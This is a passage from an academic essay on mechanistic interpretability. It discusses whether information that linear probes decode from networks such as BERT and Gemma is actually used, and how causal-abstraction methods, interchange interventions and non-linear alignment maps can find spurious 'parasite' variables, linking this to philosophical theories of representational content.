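Researchers ran removal experiments before anyone had stated these conditions. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) asked which linguistic properties BERT uses when it predicts words. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, projected the activations onto the subspace that the classifier ignores, and trained a new classifier on what was left. They repeated this until no linear classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label, then passed the remaining activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In a second control, they gave the correct labels back to a retrained prediction layer to see whether losing the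 property accounted for the damage to BERT's predictions.

BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94%.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, fine | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
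| Start of phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

The two phrase properties resemble tense in the small network. Probes predicted them far more accurately than the 59% that guessing would give, yet removing them did not hurt performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt performance. Elazar and colleagues concluded that high probe accuracy does not show that a later part of the network uses the information, and this conclusion has held up.

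The evidence that BERT uses part of speech is good, because removing random directions did much less damage. The evidence about dependencies is poor, because the test removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in a BERT activation, and removing any 738 would leave little for the prediction layer to read. The finding about phrases concerns only what the prediction layer reads at the very end, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used phrase boundaries. In that test, the word being predicted was also visible in BERT's input. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at 58%, and removing phrase starts and ends lowered it by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries in the task it learned.

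### What a probe weights and what the output depends on

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied whether the features a probe relies on are the ones the network relies on. They gave factual statements to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a 9-billion-parameter model, told it to answer incorrectly, and recorded whether it replied "True" or "False". A linear probe on layer 20 separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

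They then used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to break down the probe. If the activation is approximately Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, the probe's score is approximately Σ *f*ᵢ(*w·d*ᵢ), so the size of *w·d*ᵢ measures how closely feature *i* lines up with the probe. They ranked the features by this size and, separately, by how strongly a small change in *f*ᵢ shifts the model's output toward "True" or "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings shared 12 features, which is a small overlap, although chance would give fewer than one.

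To test the features directly, Tiwari and colleagues subtracted their contributions *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ from the activation. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model kept giving a valid "True" or "False". The probe-only features had a larger effect on the probe's score than the shared ones. When they ranked features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller, at 12% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones.

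This probe found a direction that affects the model's output, although the title suggests that the model ignores what the probe reads. Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18% of answers. Removing sixteen features that Tiwari and colleagues chose by combining alignment with how strongly each feature is active flipped 17.6%. Inferring a probe's meaning from the features that align best with its weights failed. Ranking features by sensitivity alone did no better, and the top features in that ranking flipped about 5%.

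Harding's condition requires the output to get worse, so flipped answers don't quite meet it either. After the 16 shared features were removed, the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%, which is a slight improvement because the model had been instructed to answer incorrectly. Of the 90 flips among 800 statements, 86 went from "True" to "False", but the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so most flips were likely to go that way. The experiment establishes that the shared features affect the answer, but not whether they carry the truth of the statement or just a leaning towards the word "True".

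### Correct answers that the model does not give

Several studies from 2026 examine cases where the model answers wrongly. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave small models prompts that assign a word, such as "apple", to one key and later assign another word to a second key, with long stretches of filler in between. The prompt then asks for the first word. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B usually failed, often by naming one of the other candidate words. On those errors, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct word 74% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing among about 50 candidates. In three harder versions of the task, the probe succeeded 12% to 39% of the time.

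Karim and colleagues describe the answer as encoded but not used, and they measure this with the ratio of used to available information, which is at most 1. Available information is I(*V*;*h*), the mutual information between the correct word *V* and the activation, and used information is I(*V*;*Y*), where *Y* is the word the model picks. Used information therefore measures how much the model's answer reveals about the correct word and, unlike Harding's notion of use, involves no intervention. For models like these, the activation almost always determines the whole prompt, so the available information is as high as it can be and the ratio drops whenever the model makes mistakes. The probe's 74% is more informative because it shows that the correct word was still linearly readable at the last step.

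Even so, a network can use information and still make a mistake. Suppose the small network's score is *n* + 2*r*, where *r* is the number of a noun between subject and verb, or zero if there is none. For "The key next to the cabinets", *n* is −1 and *r* is +1, so the score is +1 and the network writes "are". A probe would find the subject's correct number in the activation. The network uses that number too, but the other noun outweighs it. Without the other noun, *n* alone would decide the verb, and without *n* the score would be +2, even further from the right answer. Karim and colleagues' interventions are consistent with this. When they copied in activations from runs where the model succeeded, those from late attention layers tended to restore the correct word, while the late feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately, worked against it. With 1,024 tokens of filler, repeating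 the assignment every 128 tokens raised accuracy from 0 to 399 out of 400. But repetition supplies the information again closer to the question, so it does not test whether the model had been using the distant copy.

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, found a similar gap with yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Some of their prompts describe a world in which, for example, smoking prevents lung cancer, so the right answer contradicts common sense. They fitted a linear probe on questions whose answers agree with common sense and tested it on 80 whose answers contradict it. In models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe was right at least 96.9% of the time. The models themselves were right between 35% and 53% of the time, and larger models did not close the gap.

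Their study compares the probe with the output and also tests whether the model uses what the probe reads, with mixed results. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they compared the outputs on 30 commonsense questions with those on the same questions with cause and effect swapped. Removing the causal direction from a late layer eliminated 96% of the difference between the two outputs, while removing a random direction had no measurable effect. But changing the activation's coordinate along the causal direction barely altered the yes-or-no answers. Replacing the entire activation with one from a matched commonsense question corrected 57% of the model's errors.

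Ding and Zhang conclude that the model uses the direction, although the direction does not determine the answer by itself. The 96% calls for some caution because they computed the direction from the differences between paired prompts, so removing it makes the two activations in a pair alike, whatever the difference between them means. A method that erases all linearly readable information about the label reduced the difference in outputs by only 22%. Transplanting a whole late activation is not specific either, since it also carries over everything else the donor prompt put there. The removal experiment also used questions that agree with common sense, where the model has no prior to overcome. As with the verb, the direction may contribute to the answer in general but be outweighed on the questions that the model gets wrong.

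Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, come closest to the case of tense. Their model has 27 million parameters and solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states instead of writing out its reasoning. Linear probes on the state that it updates less often predicted with 88% accuracy whether a Sudoku cell breaks the rule for its row, and with 96% accuracy whether a proposed route through a maze is a valid path from start to goal. Removing the probes' directions hurt performance no more than removing random directions. Wiping out the whole state at every step cut accuracy on Sudoku cells by 19 points, so the state itself clearly matters. Features from a sparse autoencoder did not locate what mattered either. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 points, and removing 50 random features lowered it by 3.4.

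Rodrigues and Kang take this as a sign that the computation is spread across the whole state. The result does show that the direction a probe finds has no special importance for the model. But the model may still use information about broken rules, because removing one direction can leave other copies of that information in place. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 22 directions before linear classifiers could no longer detect where phrases ended, and 36 for where they began, even though each of those properties has only two values.

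### Incomplete and unselective removal

Researchers can measure whether an edit removes what it should and nothing else. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) did so for subject–verb agreement in BERT. They trained validation probes for two properties, the grammatical number of the subject and the grammatical number of a non-subject noun just before the verb. They trained these probes on different sentences from those used to build the interventions. An intervention on the first property should leave the second unchanged.

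Completeness measures how far the intervention achieves its aim. If the aim is to remove number, the validation probe should give singular and plural a probability of one half each, and completeness is 1 − 2δ, where δ is the distance of its prediction from one half. If the aim is to switch singular to plural, completeness is the probability the probe now gives to "plural". Selectivity measures how little the intervention changes the prediction about the other noun. Hewitt and Liang use the same word for a different measure in their control tasks. Completeness and selectivity correspond roughly to Harding's ablation and control conditions, with a single property to control for.

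In the final layer, the removal method behind amnesic probing had a selectivity of 0.78 but a completeness of only 0.33, the score it would get if the validation probe still gave either singular or plural a probability of about 0.83. AlterRep, which uses the same linear classifiers to push activations toward the other grammatical number, had a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72. Non-linear methods that switch the number by following a probe's gradient were fairly complete, at 0.73 to 0.89, but their selectivity was at most 0.40. No method was reliable at every layer. The non-linear methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, which suggests that using only linear probes may be adequate near BERT's output but too restrictive in lower layers.

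If the output stays the same after an attempt to remove a property, that is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use the property, unless someone has checked that the information is gone. But completeness may also have been low because the validation probes were not trained on activations without number, so their predictions about them may be unreliable. Canby and colleagues point out that no English noun has its number "nullified". If a researcher switches "boy" to plural, the result can be compared with a sentence containing "boys", but no sentence corresponds to an activation without number. They think any method of removing a property has this problem. They also found that more reliable interventions had larger effects on behaviour, and that at most settings AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy from 98.6% to almost zero. These results are strong evidence that BERT uses the information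 about number in its final layer.

### Activations that the network never produces

An activation without number is one example of what *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls a divergent activation, an edited activation that lies outside the set that real inputs of the intended class produce. Divergence is harmless if the unusual aspects of the activation don't affect what later layers compute, and pernicious if it switches on a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural activations but affects the output after the edit. Hao and Linzen's strongest edits to BERT may well have been divergent, because setting α to 5 changed each coordinate λ to −4λ, which is four times as far from zero on the opposite side.

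A hidden pathway can make unused information look used. For example, the two-coordinate network could have an extra unit *u* = max(0, 1 − |*t*|) and a score of *n* − 2*u*. On every real sentence *t* is +1 or −1, so *u* is zero, the score is *n*, and tense makes no difference. Setting *t* to zero raises *u* to 1, so the score for a plural subject falls from 1 to −1 and the network gets every plural verb wrong. This edit satisfies both of Harding's conditions, because it makes the tense probe uncertain and leaves number unchanged. By her test, the network would therefore count as using tense to choose its verbs. Harding warns that an intervention can push activations too far from their usual values and cause strange behaviour, but neither condition rules out such an intervention. Swapping *t* between +1 and −1 would correctly show that tense is unused, because the network produces both values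 by itself.

Exchanging values between real inputs can also mislead when it involves only part of the activation. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that takes a number *x* and returns it. Its hidden layer is (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second can affect the output but is always zero, so only the third passes *x* along. An input of 1 gives the hidden layer (1, 0, 1), and an input of 3 gives (3, 0, 3). Their components along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 are 1/√2 and 3/√2, so replacing the first component with the second adds (1, 1, 0) to the hidden layer for 1. The hidden layer becomes (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

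The network now behaves as if its input had been 3, but the unit that carries the input still has the value 1. The edit activated a normally inactive unit, using the variation of a unit that has no effect. A researcher could easily mistake the chosen direction for one that carries *x*.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a store and John then gives a bottle of milk to someone, so it should prefer "Mary" to "John". Earlier work had found that certain attention heads pass on which of the two names came first, and that the feed-forward block in layer 8 contributes little. Replacing that block's entire activation with one from a sentence with the names in the other order strengthened the preference for the right name by 8%. But when the researchers replaced the activation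 along only a single direction, chosen to have the greatest effect, the preference fell by 47%. Most of this drop depended on a part of the direction that the block's output weights ignore, and removing that part shrank the drop to 13.5%.

They also reported a sound result, for a direction in the residual stream (the running sum of all the layers' outputs). This direction cut the preference by 141%, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong name. With the corresponding part taken out, the direction still cut the preference by 127.5%. They argue that edits to the residual stream are less prone to this illusion than edits inside a block. This is somewhat reassuring about the number directions in BERT, because Hao and Linzen edited the output of whole layers.

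Researchers dispute how common such illusions are. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that by this definition even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions, and that the practical cases are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their edits. Makelov and colleagues grant part of the first point in their original paper. In their three-unit network, rotating the coordinates makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the input, so the labels depend on the choice of axes. They also allow for another description of their results, in which a block contains two directions that both carry the information and normally cancel out. They find this implausible because it would have to be true of almost every feed-forward block between two communicating components.

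The toy networks are clear cases because their designers know which route the signal takes. As *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, nobody knows this about a real network, so there is no set of interventions known to have worked for the right reason that researchers could use to test a method for spotting those that worked for the wrong one. Researchers can still gather indirect evidence by comparing an edit to one direction with an edit to the whole component and by checking whether the edited activation resembles natural ones.

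### How far the evidence reaches

Steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to push the output a certain way, has the same weakness. Its success shows that the later layers can respond to the direction, as they could to the silent second unit in the three-unit network, but not that the direction carries anything when nobody is steering. Failure is also ambiguous, because the push may have been too weak or other copies of the information may have counteracted it. Joshi and colleagues mention accurate probes whose directions do not steer the model reliably, and circuits whose removal suppresses a behaviour on test inputs but not on different ones. In their view, a successful intervention on refusal supports the claim that changing this activation changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that this is the mechanism of refusal or that the effect will carry over to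 new ways of tricking the model.

Outside researchers can edit the internals of all the models in these studies, and none of the models is close to the strongest current systems. Elazar and colleagues and Canby and colleagues both used BERT. Tiwari and colleagues ran their main analysis on one layer of one model with one autoencoder. Ding and Zhang compared probe results with the answers of models of up to 72 billion parameters, but their removal experiment used a single model and 30 pairs of questions. Karim and colleagues tested mostly artificial tasks, and the puzzle solver that Rodrigues and Kang studied is not a language model. A few good cases are enough to refute the inference that a network uses whatever a probe can decode. But we can't estimate from them what share of the information that probes find in a large language model goes unused, and there is no reason to expect the share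 in BERT to be similar.

### Whether unused information can still represent something

If use is a condition on representation, the two-coordinate network does not represent tense. One reason to doubt this conclusion is that researchers test use on one task at a time. In a language model, the activation at one word also feeds the computation at later words, so information about tense that does not affect the next verb may affect a verb in the following sentence. The network may also have already used the information in earlier layers, as BERT perhaps had with phrase boundaries by its last layer. Harding's definition allows for this because it ties use to a stated task. A researcher who finds no use on one task should name that task.

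Failures on particular inputs don't rule out representation either. If Ding and Zhang's causal direction helps produce the answer on ordinary questions, it is reasonable to say that the model also represents causal direction on the unusual ones, where something else determined the answer. On Harding's account, the vehicle is the whole pattern of activations, and a pattern can have a use even if some of its instances are not used.

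Counting information as represented is harder to defend when it has had no use on any task so far. Baker and colleagues' example of a memorised foreign phrase suggests counting it if later learning could draw on it. Canby and colleagues distinguish whether a model already uses a property from whether further training could teach it to. Earlier critics of removal methods had tested the second, and found that models could often be trained to use information that was supposed to have been removed. That is a fair objection to a method for deleting information, but it is little evidence about how the existing model works. Availability for learning is also a very weak requirement, since further training could in principle teach a model to use even whether the prompt has an odd number of letters.

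Someone who wants to count unused information as represented therefore needs a stricter rule, for example that the information must be linearly readable, or that training must have put it there for some purpose. Linear readability can help explain why a network is easy to retrain. Suppose an engineer retrains only the last step of the two-coordinate network to choose between "is" and "was" for singular subjects. This takes little training because *t* already tracks tense, so the network needs only one new weight on *t*. But that doesn't explain anything about the verbs the original network chose.

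## Content as causal role, and why almost any role can be found

Requiring that the network use a state rules out some candidates, but it does not settle what the remaining states represent. A state that changes the verb might mean "plural subject" or "plural verb due". Some philosophers think that a state's causal role, the pattern of its causes and effects inside the system, fixes its content wholly or in part.

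Gilbert Harman and Ned Block developed this idea as conceptual-role semantics. It is most convincing for logical words. A state plausibly means "and" if a thinker moves into it from two separate beliefs and moves from it to either of them. For a word like "key", the role has to include more, and Harman included links to perception and action. Block treated the role inside the head as one factor in meaning and the connection to the world as another. In 1975, Robert Cummins gave a general account of a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of the whole system. In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that language models may capture important aspects of meaning because meaning depends largely on how internal states relate to one another.

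If a state's content depends on its causal role, we need a way to find out what that role is. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose a precise method in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

In causal abstraction, a researcher compares a network with a simpler algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as a set of named variables, each computed from earlier ones, and specifies a map from the network's activations to the values of those variables. The algorithm abstracts the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

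The main example in Geiger and colleagues is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have used to test abstract thought in children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the same relation holds in both. Two diamonds and two smiling faces get a "yes". So do a diamond with a square and a smiling face with a frowning one, since both pairs differ. Two diamonds and a pair of differing faces get a "no". An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

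- *B*₁ is 1 if the first two objects are the same, and 0 otherwise.
- *B*₂ is 1 if the last two objects are the same, and 0 otherwise.
- The answer is "yes" if *B*₁ = *B*₂.

A small hand-built network, adapted from one in the same paper, performs this task on four inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its hidden layer has four units:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), *h*₃ = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄), *h*₄ = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃)

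Let *a* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ and *b* = *h*₃ + *h*₄. The later layers compute *y* = max(0, |*a* − *b*| − 0.99(*a* + *b*)), and the network outputs "yes" if *y* is zero. The map sets *B*₁ to 1 when *h*₁ = *h*₂, and *B*₂ to 1 when *h*₃ = *h*₄.

An interchange intervention tests this map. The researcher runs the network on one input, called the base, and replaces part of its activation with the values from another input, the source. Suppose the base is (0, 0, 1, 0), where the first pair match and the second pair differ. Then *a* is 0, *b* is 1, *y* is 0.01 and the answer is "no". In the source (0, 0, 1, 1), the second pair match, so *h*₃ and *h*₄ are both zero. Copying those two values into the base run makes *b* and *y* zero, and the answer becomes "yes". The algorithm gives the same result when *B*₂ changes from 0 to 1. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs on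 which the network and algorithm agree. Here it is 100%. This test is more demanding than ablation because it checks whether the algorithm predicts the network's answer after the change, not just whether the network does worse.

Geiger and colleagues suggest that a network's vehicles inherit the contents of the variables they implement. In this network, *h*₃ and *h*₄ together represent that the last two objects are the same. The suggestion assumes that the inputs and outputs already have contents, and leaves open whether causal role is all there is to content.

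Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own units. In earlier work on hierarchical equality, Geiger and others could not match *B*₁ and *B*₂ to sets of units in a trained network, but they could after rotating the space of activations. Their method, distributed alignment search, trains an invertible function φ, the alignment map. An intervention computes φ(*h*) for base and source, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, and applies φ⁻¹ to convert the result back to an ordinary activation, from which the network continues as usual. Gradient descent adjusts φ to make the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed.

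### Any algorithm in any network

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires φ to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any invertible function, and proved that every algorithm for a task then abstracts every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts and digital images can.
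- No layer discards information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answer to every input.

These conditions are weak. The second holds almost surely for transformers with exact arithmetic. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce nearly every token.

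The proof constructs φ. Actual inputs produce only countably many activations, but there are uncountably many real numbers, so φ can map each of these activations to a list of coordinates, any one of which identifies the whole activation. Since no information about the input has been lost, that one coordinate also identifies the input, and therefore the value of every variable in the algorithm.

Suppose the first coordinate stands for *B*₂ and is copied from a source into a base. The first coordinate of the resulting list identifies the source, and the others identify the base. Together they determine the algorithm's answer with *B*₁ from the base and *B*₂ from the source. No real input produces this mixed list, so φ⁻¹ can send it to any activation not already assigned. The proof uses one from which the later layers give the algorithm's answer. The third condition guarantees at least one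 such activation, and because networks are continuous, there is a whole region of them around it, with enough room for every mixed list to have its own. The fifth condition covers runs without any intervention, where the network itself has to agree with the algorithm.

The resulting map is an enormous lookup table. It calculates the answer and then selects an activation that makes the network produce it, so the network need not contain anything that tracks whether two objects are the same. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as extreme overfitting and note that the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

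Their experiments show that people often can. They used reversible neural networks as non-linear maps and tested them on new combinations of inputs. On hierarchical equality, rotations matched the algorithm well in the early layers of a small trained network but much less well in the third, which would suggest that the variables are hard to find there. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. With the most complex maps, accuracy exceeded 80% even in untrained networks with random weights.

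For language models, the task was indirect object identification, the earlier example with Mary and John, in which the model has to end a sentence with the right name. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the two names recur in the same order or the reverse order. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy in randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters, even though the largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000 and the two smallest never learned it.

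These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They also raise a problem for inferring content directly from causal role. If a good score under some map is enough to establish a role, then an untrained network contains a vehicle with the role of "the names recur in the same order". But that variable can't explain how the network chooses the right name, because the network doesn't do so.

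For one algorithm, interchange accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. This algorithm copies the first object into a variable and computes the answer from that copy and the other objects. Sutter and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to maps that were too small, since the first object seems recoverable from the activations. Geiger and colleagues cite the difficulty of learning such maps as a sign of how contrived they are. That is fair for this algorithm, but the maps for the equality variables and for the order of names were not hard to learn.

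### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Philosophers faced a version of this problem decades earlier. If a physical system runs a program whenever its states can be mapped onto the program's states, then almost everything runs almost every program. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that any ordinary object, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton. The rock passes through a series of distinct physical states, and we can label each one as the state the automaton would be in at that point. John Searle similarly said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar under some description of its molecules.

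These mappings cover only what actually happens, not what the rock would have done had the program received a different input. David Chalmers replied that a real implementation must also match the program in these counterfactual cases. He also required each part of the program's state to correspond to a separate part of the physical system, with the same causal relations between the parts. Many philosophers thought requirements like these solved the problem.

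Geiger and colleagues recognise the 2025 theorem as a stronger argument of the same type. Its maps assign each variable its own coordinate and give the right result for every interchange intervention. Causal and counterfactual conditions are therefore not enough without some limit on how the parts may be defined.

### Allowing only linear maps

The obvious limit is to allow only rotations, or only linear maps, and some evidence supports it. In the experiments on language models, linear maps scored well only late in training, and their scores roughly tracked the model's own performance. Geiger and colleagues list work on arithmetic, sentiment, syntax and factual recall that finds variables with linear methods, and they know of no pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly. However, one group trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences and found a non-linear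 encoding, in which a vector's direction stored a symbol's identity and the vector's order of magnitude stored the symbol's position in the sequence.

Sutter and colleagues find the linear restriction intuitively appealing but cannot justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself, so they too may learn part of the task. The restriction is also circular, because researchers would like to use causal abstraction to find out how networks encode information, and they can't do that if they must assume the answer first.

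A further problem is that linear maps can find variables that the network does not use, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) showed. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first, *g*, is −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine, and has no effect on the output. The second, *n*, is −1 if the subject is singular and +1 if it is plural, and determines the verb. "The man" gives (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1), so both get "is".

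The linear, invertible map φ(*g*, *n*) = (*g*, *n* − *g*) sends "the man" to (−1, 0) and "the woman" to (1, −2). Copying the first coordinate from the woman to the man gives (1, 0), which φ⁻¹ maps to *g* = 1 and *n* = 1, so the network writes "are". Copying it from the man to the woman gives *n* = −3, and the verb stays singular. So whenever base and source differ in gender, the network behaves as if feminine subjects took plural verbs. The map has combined a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated one that controls the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature, and prove that a linear map can produce one whenever the inputs are far enough apart along the first direction relative to the change needed along the second.

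They found this false rule in Pythia-1B by adding a two-by-two linear transformation to an ordinary rotation. The rule is easy to reject because the unedited model writes "is" after "the woman". But researchers had taken their other case seriously. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one, because 7 and 4 make more than 9, while adding 18 and 11 does not. If a model has a variable for the carry, swapping in its value from "18 and 11" should change the answer to "27 and 64" from 91 to 81. Rotations had not revealed such a variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but the slightly more flexible map revealed one that controlled the answer.

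The model does not seem to rely on the two dimensions that the map found. Removing them lowered accuracy on two-digit addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1%. Back-up mechanisms could be hiding a larger effect, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge. But the direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one could also be made to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would never do. Together, these findings are good evidence that the model adds in some other way, or at least in some other place.

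Restricting the maps is still useful because it makes it possible for the test to fail. In *Parasite Features*, rotations alone gave much weaker control than the richer maps did. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also uses rotations, to search for a carry variable in four-digit addition. On 64 new pairs of problems, the swap produced the predicted answer 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another. Another possible restriction is to forbid the map from amplifying anything, which would exclude the map in the example about gender. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) does this by bounding the size of the linear maps in its definition of a representation. But this restriction still allows rotations, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that even rotations can yield parasite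 features under stricter conditions.

### Natural vehicles and independent contents

The problem may lie with the vehicles, the internal states said to carry content. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for hierarchical equality with two intermediate variables. *D*₁ is 1 if the first two objects are the same. *D*₂ is the final answer, computed in a single step from all four objects, and the output copies it. *D*₁ affects nothing, and no variable records whether the last two objects are the same. But *D*₁ equals *D*₂ exactly when those two objects match, so a map can define *B*₂, the original algorithm's variable for that match, as "*D*₁ equals *D*₂" and recover the original algorithm.

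This requires peculiar interventions. To set *B*₁ to 0, we have to hold *D*₁ at 0 and also replace the rule for *D*₂ with one that gives 1 when the last two objects differ. An operation that rewires the circuit, rather than a state of the circuit, then carries the content "the first two are the same". One could therefore require that vehicles belong to the system as it stands. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes a related distinction between exact agreement under intervention and knowing where in the network each variable is represented, which requires assigning each variable its own separate block of the network.

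It is hard to say which blocks are natural. We could accept only interventions that leave the network in a state it could have reached by itself. This would rule out the construction in the 2025 theorem, which maps every mixed list to an activation that no input produces, but it would not rule out every parasite feature. In the example above, swapping the woman's gender into the man's activation gives (1, 1), which is the activation for "the women". Every part of that state is natural, and only the connection between the parts is spurious.

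A different strategy is to settle what the vehicles represent before asking which algorithm they implement. Philosophers including Michael Rescorla, Oron Shagrir and Mark Sprevak have argued that computation depends on representation in this way. A map could then assign "these two are the same" to a state only if something other than the map gives the state that content. This may well be the right approach, but it gives up on explaining content by causal role alone, since we would need a state's content to decide which role it has. A more modest version of the causal-role view still works, in which content depends partly on role and partly on some further relation, such as information or training history.

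Researchers could also draw on theories of the subject matter. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, responds to the 2025 theorem by proposing that linguistic theory supply the variables to look for, such as phonological rules and syntactic dependencies. This would exclude a rule that ties a verb's number to its subject's gender. But it restricts only the algorithms, not the maps, so the parasitic carry would still pass, because any textbook account of addition includes a carry.

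### Predicting what happens on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues are less troubled by the theorem. If explaining a system means knowing how to control it and what it would do under various changes, then even the most contrived map explains the network, since with it we know exactly how to make the network behave as the algorithm would. They keep this minimal notion of implementation but say that some true claims of implementation explain little. They argue that we usually want to know what the system will do with inputs that nobody has tried, or after further training.

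They imagine a child who can do the task with shapes and faces. If the child uses the algorithm with *B*₁ and *B*₂, the child should also succeed with arrows, provided he or she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. Failure would show that the internal state we called "same" meant at most "same shape or same facial expression". Generalisation therefore matters to content as well as to explanation, because it helps determine how broad the content is.

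The non-linear maps do badly on a test like this. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with others, interchange accuracy was low. The earlier 100% came from new sentences with familiar names. A map that had found how a model tracks the order of names should not depend on which names they are. In 2025, however, Huang and colleagues found that variables located with linear maps help predict whether a model will be right on unusual versions of a task. In one version, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two limits has to do so in Turkish lira.

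How much a successful intervention shows depends on what was new about the inputs. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) separates three results that are easy to confuse: an intervention that works, one that works again on a fresh split of the data, and one that still works when the input format changes. It cites earlier work that found interventions that changed a model's behaviour but did not carry over to new formats.

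Parasite features are harder to catch this way. The false rule about gender worked on held-out sentences, as we should expect, because if one direction separates masculine from feminine subjects in general, and another controls the number of verbs in general, then a map that joins them should generalise too. Generalisation under intervention is therefore not enough, and the variable should also help predict what the network does when nobody intervenes, including its mistakes. If Llama's carry variable were genuine, we would expect at least some of the model's wrong sums to be off by ten in cases where the variable had the wrong value. A separate difficulty is explaining how such a value can be wrong on a causal-role view, because an algorithm that includes the mistake would fit the network better.

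### Contents as modelling tools

Some philosophers would say we have been expecting too much of content. Frances Egan holds that the mathematical function a mechanism computes provides the real explanation in a computational theory, and that everyday contents such as "edge" or "face" are a gloss that theorists add to connect the theory with what they want explained. Rosa Cao also ties representational claims to their usefulness in explanation. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, argues that philosophers have moved too fast from the success of representational explanations to the question of what representation is. He asks instead what talk of representation enables scientists to do.

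Richmond's answer is that treating parts of a system as representations lets researchers use the structure of one domain as a model of another. Someone who finds a computer on a beach and wants to know how it works will probably think of its voltages as 1s and 0s and of its circuits as logic gates. This suggests which models to try, gives them a vocabulary for the machine's parts, and shows which part should correspond to which element of the model. Richmond's more elaborate example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for astronomical calculation. When researchers debate which astronomical relationship one of its parts, a pin in a slot, represents, they are debating which function best describes how the part moves, and that doesn't depend on whether the pin really represents the Moon.

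A pragmatist sees no reason to label a state of the untrained language model "the names recur in the same order", because the label doesn't help anyone predict or understand what the model does. The same label may be useful for a trained model. Richmond doesn't think this makes explanations arbitrary, and he calls his account realist, because a model of a system's causal structure can be accurate or inaccurate.

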